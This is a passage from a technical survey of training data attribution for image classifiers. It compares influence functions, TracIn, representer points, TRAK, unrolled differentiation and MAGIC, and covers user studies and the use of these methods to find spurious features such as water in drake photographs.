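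$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(g(x_i;\theta),g(x_i;\theta^s)\big)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training images. It measures change by the Bregman divergence $D_i$, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line prediction from the old one. For an ordinary classifier, this means training on the original network's predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed image, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. The resulting network, the PBRF, has forgotten one image and otherwise changed as little as possible.

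The unfinished mean illustrates the difference. The program had stopped at 5, and full retraining without the 10 gives 2, a change of −3. With $\lambda=0$, the PBRF minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$, which gives 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence estimate is ¼ × (5 − 10) = −1.25. This is much closer to the PBRF's change than to the change from retraining, because the PBRF leaves out the effect of finishing the training.

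To test this on real networks, Bae and his co-authors trained each one on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random images, one at a time. The rank correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss were:

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Continuing from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
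| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 images, most of the values in the first two columns are compatible with no relationship. The agreement with the PBRF is much stronger, and across all their tasks the first three gaps were larger than the two errors. This explains how the formula can be mathematically sound and still fail to predict retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later adopted the PBRF as its target, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the original form's poor performance in practice.

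Bae and colleagues suggest using the PBRF as the standard for judging influence estimates, since tasks such as finding mislabelled images do not require exact retraining. This is reasonable for debugging a finished network, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the network would have called a husky a wolf if it had never been trained on a certain photograph. The PBRF also contains the damping constant $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses, so two researchers who choose different constants measure different quantities.

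Influence functions can still predict the results of retraining better than these single-image tests suggest. Wang and colleagues started from EK-FAC and improved the solution with a few hundred steps of the stochastic series. For a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised the LDS from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged scores over several networks. But this test used random halves of the training set, and Wang's team averaged the outputs over several runs to reduce noise. The estimates can therefore rank large random subsets reasonably well even if they are poor predictors of the effect of one image in one training run.

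Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a theoretical reason why influence functions can work without a single optimum. They treat training as drawing a network at random from a distribution that depends on the data. Under certain assumptions, they prove that influence functions approximate the result of unrolled differentiation after long enough training. Unrolled differentiation traces an image's effect through each step of a training run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that this technique assumes neither a unique optimum nor that training has converged.

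## Estimates from the course of training and from gradients

Influence functions assume that training ended at a single best set of weights, which is seldom true of a deep network. A program can avoid this assumption by recording the training steps. A training image affects the weights only through the steps that use it, so records of those steps can help estimate its effect.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, first consider training in which each step uses one image. Each step slightly changes the loss on a test image, and they attribute that change to the training image used. A training image's ideal TracIn score is the total reduction in the test image's loss over all the steps that used it. The scores of all the training images add up to the total reduction in that loss during training.

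*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that training on one image at a time would be far too slow. When a step uses a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among its images. TracIn therefore approximates the change by the learning rate times the dot product of the test gradient and the batch gradient. The batch gradient is an average over images, so each image has its own share of the estimate. On a small MNIST network, these estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes at each step.

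Repeating the calculation for every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version uses $k$ saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. The formula assumes that training uses each image exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. For a network with two weights and two checkpoints, the calculation might look like this:

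| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient for the training image | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Gradient for the test image | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Dot product | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Contribution | 0.5 | −0.01 |

The score is 0.49, so training on this image lowered the test loss by roughly that amount. The second checkpoint alone would give −0.01, which would suggest that the image was slightly harmful. Garima's team recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and warn that the final network alone can give noisy results. Tailor and colleagues used only the final checkpoint when they looked for CIFAR-10 training images with a planted pattern. The dot product found 1.0% of them, about the same as random selection.

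Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by changing the labels of 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, training a ResNet-56 on all the images, and ranking each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method described below. All three methods used only the last layer.

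This is good evidence that TracIn finds mislabelled images, but weaker evidence that it measures influence on other predictions. When the training image and the test image are the same, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, which tends to be large for images that are hard for the network to classify. Park and colleagues compared TracIn with datamodels, which estimate influence by retraining on random subsets, and found a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of scores on CIFAR-10.

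### Splitting a logit among training images

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that requires only the finished network and the training set. The method divides a logit exactly into contributions from the training images if the training loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the last layer's squared weights, and if training has reached a point where the gradient for that layer is zero.

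At such a point, the pull of the penalty towards zero exactly balances the pull of the training images. The last layer's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training images' features, meaning the activations that enter that layer. Multiplying by the test image's features $f(x)$ gives the logit for class $c$:

$$S_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ic}\;f(x_i)\cdot f(x),\qquad \alpha_{ic}=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial S_c(x_i)} .$$

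For the usual softmax loss, $\alpha_{ic}$ is $(1-p)/(2\lambda n)$ if image $i$ has label $c$ and $-p/(2\lambda n)$ if it doesn't, where $p$ is the probability the network gives class $c$ for that image. Suppose $2\lambda n=1$. An image of a wolf with a "wolf" probability of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2. If the dot product of its features with the test image's is 4, it adds 0.8 to the "wolf" logit. An image of a husky with a "wolf" probability of 0.3 has a weight of −0.3. If its dot product is 3, it lowers the logit by 0.9.

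Most networks don't meet the two conditions exactly. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's probabilities. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between old and new probabilities was almost 1. Refitting took about 7 seconds, and scoring the whole training set then took 0.1 seconds per test image, compared with 267 seconds for an influence function.

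In one example, a network mislabelled 12 of 181 test photographs of antelopes as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the "antelope" logit most. All four showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. The paper suggests removing such images or allowing several labels per photograph.

The division of the logit among training images doesn't predict the effect of removing one and retraining. If the training set has two copies of an image, each gets half of their joint contribution. After one is removed, the retrained network fits the other less well, so the remaining copy's weight rises and replaces part of the missing contribution. Like other last-layer methods, this one also leaves out an image's effect on the earlier layers during training.

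Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, extend the idea to every layer by saving every weight update. A layer's weights are the sum of its updates (plus the random starting weights, which they leave out), so its output is a sum of contributions from training steps. To trace each step to a class, they trained a VGG-16 on batches whose loss came from a single class. This required modifying batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the batch's average. The network reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they acknowledge is below the state of the art. The method can't be applied to a network whose updates weren't saved during training.

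### TRAK

Park and colleagues approximate the whole network, instead of only its last layer, by a model simple enough for influence formulas to work well. TRAK has five steps:

1. **Linearise.** Measure the output as $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The training loss then has the form of a two-class logistic regression. Near the final weights, treat $f$ as a linear function of the weights, so that the gradient of $f$ plays the part of the input image.
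2. **Project.** Multiply each gradient, which may have ten million entries, by a random matrix to reduce it to a few thousand numbers.
3. **Score.** With $\phi_i$ for the projected gradient of training image $i$ and $\Phi$ for the matrix of all of them, compute
$$\tau_i=\phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$
4. **Average.** Repeat for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
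5. **Shrink.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

The projection works because random projections nearly preserve dot products. With 4,000 numbers, the dot product of two gradients of length 1 is typically off by about 0.02. In step 3, the inverse matrix takes the place of the inverse Hessian. For a single network, the score is an influence function with the Gauss–Newton approximation, so TRAK still treats each network as being at an optimum of its own linear approximation. TRAK doesn't assume that all training runs reach the same optimum, and the averaging reduces the effect of differences between runs.

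Averaging over more networks raised the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and datamodel scores on CIFAR-10 from 0.19 with 20 networks to 0.26 with 100. Both correlations are low, but clearly better than the 0.03 for influence functions. TRAK scores from 100 networks were about as good as datamodels from 50,000 networks at finding training images whose removal flips a prediction.

The networks need not be independent. Using 100 checkpoints from only five training runs lowered the linear datamodelling score (LDS) from 0.355 to 0.329. The LDS compares the predicted results of retraining on random subsets with the actual results. Stopping training early lowered the score more. In another test with 100 networks, the LDS was 0.10 after one pass over the data and 0.31 after 25.

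Park's team also tested TRAK on a small version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 to process images. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples that TRAK scored highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the network. Its measure of how well the image and caption matched fell by 0.36. Removing the 400 most similar examples lowered it by 0.11, and removing those chosen by TracIn had no significant effect.

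### Following an effect to the end of training

TracIn performs poorly partly because it counts each step's immediate effect and ignores how later steps change that effect. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, starting at 0, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5. The first step trains on $z=2$ and moves $\theta$ to 1, and the second trains on $z=6$ and moves it to 3.5, so the immediate effects are 1 and 2.5. Without the first step, $\theta$ would have ended at 3, so that step changed the final value by only 0.5, half its immediate effect.

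Unrolled differentiation keeps track of this. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for leaving image $z$ out of step $s$ in a run of $T$ steps. Apart from a division by the batch size, the test loss rises by about

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

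where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch in step $t$. Each factor in the product describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the effect. In the example, the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The same formula shows how TracIn and influence functions are related. Suppose an image has the same gradient in each of 50 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how much each method multiplies the product of the training and test gradients along a direction with a given curvature:

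| Curvature | TracIn | Unrolled differentiation | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 4.9 | 100 |

Unrolled differentiation gives the correct estimate in both directions. The influence function is also correct in the steep direction, where training has converged, and TracIn is nearly correct in the flat direction, where training has barely begun.

It needs a Hessian for every step of the run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces a version called SOURCE that requires less computation. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as stationary within each. For a segment of $K$ steps with curvature $h$, the multiplier is $\big(1-(1-\eta h)^K\big)/h$, the formula used for the middle column of the table. SOURCE estimates the curvatures with EK-FAC, the factorised approximation from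 the previous section. SOURCE did especially well on networks that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. As Wang and colleagues note, it also assumes that gradients and curvatures are independent of each other within a segment, so its accuracy depends on how steadily training proceeds.

### Exact differentiation of a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom dispense with these approximations. Their method, MAGIC, gives every training image a weight $w_i$ in the loss, equal to 1 in the original run. If the starting weights and the order of the batches are fixed, the final test loss depends only on these weights, and a program can compute the exact derivative for all of them in one backward pass:

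1. Train the network, saving enough to recreate the state at any step.
2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one step. Record how the weight $w_i$ of each image in that batch affected the result, and convert the gradient into one for the previous state.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up the records for each image.

If the output is $\theta$ itself, the gradient in the example above starts at 1. At the last step, the number 6 has an influence of 2.5, and the gradient passed back is 0.5. At the step before, the number 2 has an influence of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Each influence equals the amount by which $\theta$ falls when that number alone is removed. Removing both numbers lowers $\theta$ by 3.5, but their influences sum to 3. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing examples is a linear approximation.

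Storing every state would take too much memory, so the program keeps a few and recomputes the rest. In practice, processing one test image takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, removing random sets of 1% of the training images and retraining with the same seed. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. Its predicted losses were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the removed share grew towards 20%, as one would expect from a linear approximation.

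Part of the gap arises because this test concerned one training run, whereas TRAK estimates an average over runs. The difference in size is harder to explain this way. MAGIC could also estimate the average by repeating the calculation for several seeds, but this would take several times as much computation.

MAGIC needs smooth training. A simple way to get it is to train the network for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit everything the network learned in those steps.

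### Many predictions for fewer runs

The computation MAGIC requires grows with the number of test images. Chen and colleagues reduce it by differentiating a weighted sum of test losses. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass through training, called a replay, gives the sum of the test images' influence scores with the same weights.

Suppose the scores of three training images are (4, 0, 2) for one test image and (1, 3, 0) for another. A replay for the sum of the two losses gives the summed scores, (5, 3, 2). To separate the test images, the program makes a forward pass through training, which gives the dot product of each test image's unknown scores with (5, 3, 2). The dot products are 24 and 14, so the multiples of (5, 3, 2) closest to each image's scores are about (3.2, 1.9, 1.3) and (1.8, 1.1, 0.7). These estimates add up to the right total but lose some of the differences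 between the test images. More replays with other mixes of the losses recover more of those differences.

Their two algorithms choose the mixes differently. MAGE, which aims for accurate scores, favours test images with large scores, while SPELL, which aims for a high LDS, gives every test image equal importance. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-9, averaged over ten seeds, the results were:

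| Method | Replays | Error in the scores | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Random mixes | 100 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| MAGIC | 500 | – | 0.91 | 0.78 |

SPELL reaches half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the replays. A better choice of mixes would probably not raise the LDS much further, since it was only 0.52 even when Chen's team chose 100 directions knowing the true scores. The 500 test images seem to depend on training images in too many different ways for 100 measurements to capture.

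### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues examined why methods that follow training give inaccurate estimates of influence. They defined the true effect as the change in test loss when an image is left out of a single step and everything else in the run stays the same. They distinguished three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the actual training, approximations in the formula, and hardware effects such as rounding, which contributed little.

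The most important mismatch was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, but many networks are trained with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Leaving out one image therefore also changes later steps through these averages. Deng's team derived a formula that includes them, and tested it on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The table gives the rank correlation with the true effects:

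| Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Matching the optimiser helped at every learning rate, but even the corrected formula was almost useless at 0.001, a common choice. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, which determines the error at each step, and with the number of steps left in training, over which the errors accumulate. The corrected formula ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly when the batch was used near the end of training.

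The paper's first remedy is to use a formula for the optimiser used in training, together with the recorded batches and learning rates. It also derives a way to estimate the error for each image without retraining. On MNIST, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so a user could discard the least reliable scores. For choosing training data, the paper recommends predicting only a few steps ahead, and fewer at high learning rates. In one test, predicting 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps at 0.0001.

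These results seem at odds with MAGIC, which the study did not test. MAGIC also uses a straight-line approximation over a whole run and reaches 0.96. Smoothness is one likely reason, since Ilyas and Engstrom chose training procedures for which a straight-line approximation works. The targets also differ, and the effect of one image in one step is far smaller than the effect of removing 500 images from the entire run.

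### Accuracy and cost at the end of 2026

Most of these methods have results for a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, though not from the same test:

| Method | Share of images removed | LDS | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, five runs | 50% | 0.33 | 5 trainings, for any number of test images |
| TRAK, 100 runs | 50% | 0.36 | 100 trainings, for any number of test images |
| EK-FAC with an improved solver | 50% | 0.6 | Several trainings, and a few hundred solver steps per test image |
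| SPELL, 500 test images | 1% | 0.45 | 100 replays and 100 forward passes |
| MAGIC | 1% | 0.91–0.96 | 3 to 5 trainings per test image |

The tests with half of the images removed average over several retrained networks, while those with 1% removed use a single fixed seed, so small differences between the two groups mean little. MAGIC's lead is too large to be explained by this difference in testing alone, and MAGIC also leads in the direct comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC. It is the most accurate of these methods for predicting how slightly different training data would have changed one particular network.

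MAGIC is also the fastest for a handful of predictions. For a single test image, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, because they do most of their computation before producing the first score. That computation hardly grows with the number of test images, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 images. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with MAGIC would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, which is enough to fit datamodels.

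The methods also differ in what they require. MAGIC needs the original training code, data and batch order, and often a modified training procedure. TRAK needs the data and the means to train more networks, TracIn needs saved checkpoints, and representer points need only the data and the final weights. An outside auditor who has only the finished network and its training set could use representer points or an influence function. To use MAGIC, the auditor would have to retrain the network, and the scores would then describe the new network.

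## Whether influential images explain a prediction

An influence score can be accurate and still explain very little. Suppose every score exactly matched the result of retraining. Someone who asked why a network had labelled a husky "wolf" could look at the five highest-scoring training photographs and learn how each one affected the prediction, but might still not know what the network had responded to or how it would label the next husky.

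### The same few images for every prediction

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The lists had 50,000 places in total but contained only 4,869 different images. The small convolutional network they studied gave these images an average probability of only 0.51, which suggests that many were unusual or mislabelled.

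The same training images may be correctly ranked as influential for many different predictions, since an image that the network fits badly can affect almost all of them. But if the same odd truck is listed as influential for a frog, a ship and a horse, it reveals something about the network while explaining very little about why the frog was classified as it was.

Barshan and colleagues therefore divide an image's influence on the test image by the square root of its influence on itself:

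$$\frac{I(z,z_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}.$$

The image with the largest relative score is the one that changes the test loss most for a fixed overall change to the network. A second version divides by the length of the weight change instead, and gave similar results. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, influence is the dot product of the two gradients (leaving out the factor $1/n$), and both versions divide it by the length of the training image's gradient. Here are three training images and two test images, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1):

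| Training image | Gradient | Influence on the two test images | Relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (6, 8) | 6 and 8 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Ordinary image A | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Ordinary image B | (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

The outlier has the most influence on both test images, but A has the highest relative score for the first and B for the second.

With relative scores, the CIFAR-10 lists contained about 26,500 different images, with an average probability of about 0.92. For a red truck that the network had labelled as a car, the top images were red cars of a similar shape and shade.

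To see whether the new lists still contained images that mattered, Barshan's team retrained a logistic regression on MNIST without the top image for each of 100 test digits:

| Image removed | Change in test loss | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Highest influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Highest relative score | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The first two losses differ by less than the margin of error, so the images chosen by the relative score affected the prediction for the test digit about as much while changing the model a tenth as much.

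But the relative score drops mislabelled images from the lists, and a developer looking for labelling errors would want to see them. Tailor and colleagues help explain this by showing that, for a network with a single output, the score doesn't depend on the training image's label. Barshan and colleagues accept that the right list depends on who is asking, and suggest a large user study to compare the two kinds of list.

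### Similar images as a rival explanation

A much simpler tool shows the training images whose activations in the last hidden layer are most like the test image's. It makes no claim about what would happen without them. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared such rankings with influence functions using three tests:

1. **Randomisation:** rank the training examples with the trained network, then with a copy that has random weights. The two rankings should be almost unrelated.
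2. **Identical class:** the top training example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
3. **Identical subclass:** merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train on those. The top example for a cat should still be a cat, not just any member of the same merged class.

The table gives average success rates over image, text and tabular datasets.

| Ranking | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
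|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Failed | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden layer (cosine) | Passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Cosine between loss gradients | Passed | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Influence functions did badly because, as Barshan's team had found, a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for all kinds of test input. Last-layer similarity did far better, and the cosine between gradients, which ignores their magnitude, did best.

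The gradient cosine's near-perfect class score comes partly from how the method is defined. For a linear classifier, the cosine between two examples' loss gradients is the cosine between their inputs times the cosine between their errors, where an error is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The errors of two examples with the same label can never have a negative dot product, so the method favours the right class. For example, two husky photographs might have the errors (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), whose dot product is 0.12. A wolf photograph with the error (0.1, −0.3, 0.2) has a dot product of −0.03 with the first husky.

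The class test also measures how sensible a list looks rather than whether it is accurate. A program that picked any photograph of the predicted class at random would pass every time. Exact influence scores could fail, because a photograph of a dog can help a network recognise a fish. Hanawa and colleagues defend the test by arguing that people may ignore a model if its explanations look illogical. That matters when designing a product, but it doesn't show that influence fails to explain what the prediction depends on.

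The similarity ranking that Singla and colleagues used takes nothing from the network whose prediction it is meant to explain. It would give the same list for an untrained network, yet removing the images on it flipped many predictions. When they retrained a different design, MobileNetV2, similarity also predicted the effects of removal better than TRAK scores from 100 ResNets or datamodels from 50,000. Only datamodels from 300,000 networks did better. A list of influential images may therefore consist largely of information about the dataset that any reasonable network would reflect.

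Similarity does not account for all of an image's influence, however. In Barshan's retraining experiment, removing the nearest neighbour had only about half the effect of removing the most influential image. Singla's team found that the cosine between gradients worked better than their own ranking for predictions that flipped after fewer than 200 removals, which are the cases where a short list of images is most likely to be useful.

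### Reasons that the viewer can't see

Even when an influential training image is correctly identified, it doesn't show which of its features mattered to the network. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour connects them when the network is using the shape. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the most helpful training images for a test image of a samosa were other samosas with a similar triangular shape, golden-brown colour and arrangement on the plate. The network could have used any of these features, or none of them.

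Koh and Liang provide stronger evidence that looking at an influential image isn't enough to understand its effect on a prediction. They altered training photographs to flip a prediction. The pixel changes were less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but the change in the network's last feature layer was about as large as the corresponding average distance. A viewer would see no difference in the photographs, although their effect on the prediction had changed.

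One reply is to identify which part of the training image matters. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence score with respect to the inputs of the four children in their hospital data, and the input recording that the patient was a child stood out. This worked because each input had a name. For a photograph, the same calculation gives only a heat map, which may highlight the samosa without showing whether its colour or shape was important.

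In controlled retraining of small language models, Sindlinger and colleagues similarly found that influential texts were relevant on average but didn't always contain the property under study.

### Five images out of thousands

An accurate short list of influential images can also omit nearly all of the influence on a prediction. If five training images each add 0.02 to the prediction's margin and 3,000 others each add 0.001, the five rank highest but add only 0.1 in total, while the others add 3. A viewer who sees only the five will probably think the prediction depends on them, although it would hardly change without them.

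This is probably common for ordinary images, since flipping a prediction often requires removing hundreds of training images. Ranking by individual score also ignores overlap between images, so all five might be versions of one photograph.

Some predictions depend on one or two training images, such as the only photograph of a swimming husky, and a short list is the right explanation for those. But it looks the same as a short list that leaves out most of the positive score. A tool could help readers tell them apart by printing the displayed images' share of the total positive score, which would be about 3% in the example above.

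### Studies with people

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people who use or build machine-learning systems in fields such as health care and recruitment. None knew of explanations based on training data. A doctor was curious about the training data but called looking into it a luxury because of the time it takes. One developer doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large dataset and wanted to see collections of relevant data instead.

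In a follow-up study, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked 31 developers to set up a debugging tool for a bird classifier that had made a mistake. The developers could rank training images by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight, and could display between one and ten images. Nobody chose to see just one, and two-thirds chose ten, the maximum, so some might have wanted more. Of their choices of action, 33% were for removal, 30% for new labels and 37% for extra weight, but most attribution methods estimate only the effect of removal.

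These studies record what people want but don't test whether the images help them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an artificial shortcut, such as a tag or striped pattern added to the photographs. They saw heat maps, scores for named concepts, training images ranked by influence, or only the predictions. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts.

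Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a classifier relied on a shortcut. Among people who were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Influential training images helped neither group. This is a poor result for a use that supporters often recommend, but it comes from one task with artificial faults. The images may still help someone with a more specific question, such as whether a particular training photograph has the wrong label.

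Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large experiment from 2021 in which heat maps helped people with image tasks no more than nearest-neighbour training images did. This is evidence for showing people training examples, but not for choosing the examples by influence. *I-CEE* (2023) describes a closer test of understanding, in which 100 people studied selected training images of birds or traffic signs and then predicted how a classifier would label new images. That study didn't use influence to select the training images either.

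There is therefore little controlled evidence about influential images for image classifiers, and the one direct test discussed here was negative. None of these studies asked people to predict the effect of retraining. An experimenter could show people a test photograph and two training images, then ask which image's removal would change the prediction more, much as earlier studies asked which of two photographs would activate a unit. Comparing influential images with images that are only similar to the test photograph would show whether the extra computation gives people useful information.

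### A near-copy and a dog

Koh and Liang's classifier for dogs and fish provides a difficult case. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a clownfish, and removing either of two training images would lower the probability of "fish" by exactly 0.04. One is a near-copy of the test photograph, perhaps taken a second later, and the other shows a dog.

A viewer understands the near-copy at once. It suggests the network may have partly memorised this scene, so the correct answer is weaker evidence that it would recognise a clownfish elsewhere. But the near-copy has the same stripes, water and lighting as the test image, so it doesn't help the viewer decide which of these the network used. A simple search for similar images would also have found the near-copy.

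The dog looks like a mistake, but its score is the less obvious finding, because a viewer could not have guessed it from the picture. Hanawa's class test would count the dog as a failure, and a similarity ranking would probably put it near the bottom. The relative score would also favour the near-copy over the dog, because the near-copy's gradient points in almost the same direction as the test image's.

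The dog photograph presumably helps because it contains something that the clownfish photograph lacks, but a viewer can't tell whether that is the fur, the legs or the living-room carpet. The viewer could compare it with other dog photographs whose scores are close to zero. If all the dogs have fur and legs but only this one is on a carpet, the viewer could then replace the carpet with grass, retrain the network, and measure the photograph's effect again.

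## Finding a fault in a classifier with both tools

One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "drake", a male duck. People usually photograph drakes on water, so a network can do well on this class by recognising the water instead of the bird. Test accuracy won't reveal the fault if the test photographs show water too. Someone may notice it only when the network misclassifies a photograph of a drake on a lawn.

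If a classifier relies on water to recognise drakes, both kinds of tool should help reveal it. A feature visualisation of a unit that raises the "drake" logit might show ripples, and many of the influential training images might show ponds.

### Ripples instead of a bird

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for faults of this kind in 232 ImageNet classes:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, since such networks have units that are easier to interpret.
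2. For each class, multiply the average activation of each unit in the last hidden layer by its weight in the class logit. Keep the five units with the largest products.
3. Show five workers the photographs that activate the unit most, heat maps of where it is active, and copies of the photographs altered to raise its activation.
4. Ask whether the unit responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose one of the last two, count the unit as spurious for that class.

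The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units they saw to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. The altered photographs helped in some cases, such as a unit whose heat map covered both a cougar and some wires. The altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) extends the study to the other 768 classes and finds 468 spurious cases among 3,840. Across all the classes, about one case in eight was spurious.

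These judgements concern what a unit responds to, not how much a prediction depends on it. To measure this dependence, Singla and Feizi added noise to parts of the photographs, keeping it weak enough to leave the content visible, and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them. The network labelled 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly without noise. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

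This is strong evidence that the network depends on the surroundings. However, the pictures came from a different network than the one tested. The water is therefore probably a shortcut that any network trained on the dataset could learn, and the study doesn't show which units in the tested network respond to it.

A picture also cannot show whether using the water is a fault. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that it is hard to decide which features are spurious without knowledge of the subject. Water may be a good cue for sorting photographs from one pond, but not for counting birds in a park.

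### Noodles and woks

Pictures can also suggest a fault that nobody was looking for. A well-known example comes from an activation atlas, which shows common combinations of units as synthesised images. Researchers compared "frying pan" with "wok" by arranging these images according to how much more they supported one class's logit than the other's. As expected, the pan side showed squarer shapes and the wok side showed rounder, deeper ones, but the wok side also had something that looked like noodles. OpenAI reports that adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time.

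The full article, *Activation Atlas*, reports tests in which small pictures were pasted onto 1,000 training photographs of a class. The classifier gave about two in five of them the intended label, and about one in two when the best corner and size were chosen for each photograph. The tests also compared each patch with one of random noise, because any patch might hide part of the pan. The article acknowledges that many pairs of classes don't reveal such patches, and that the tests used a single network.

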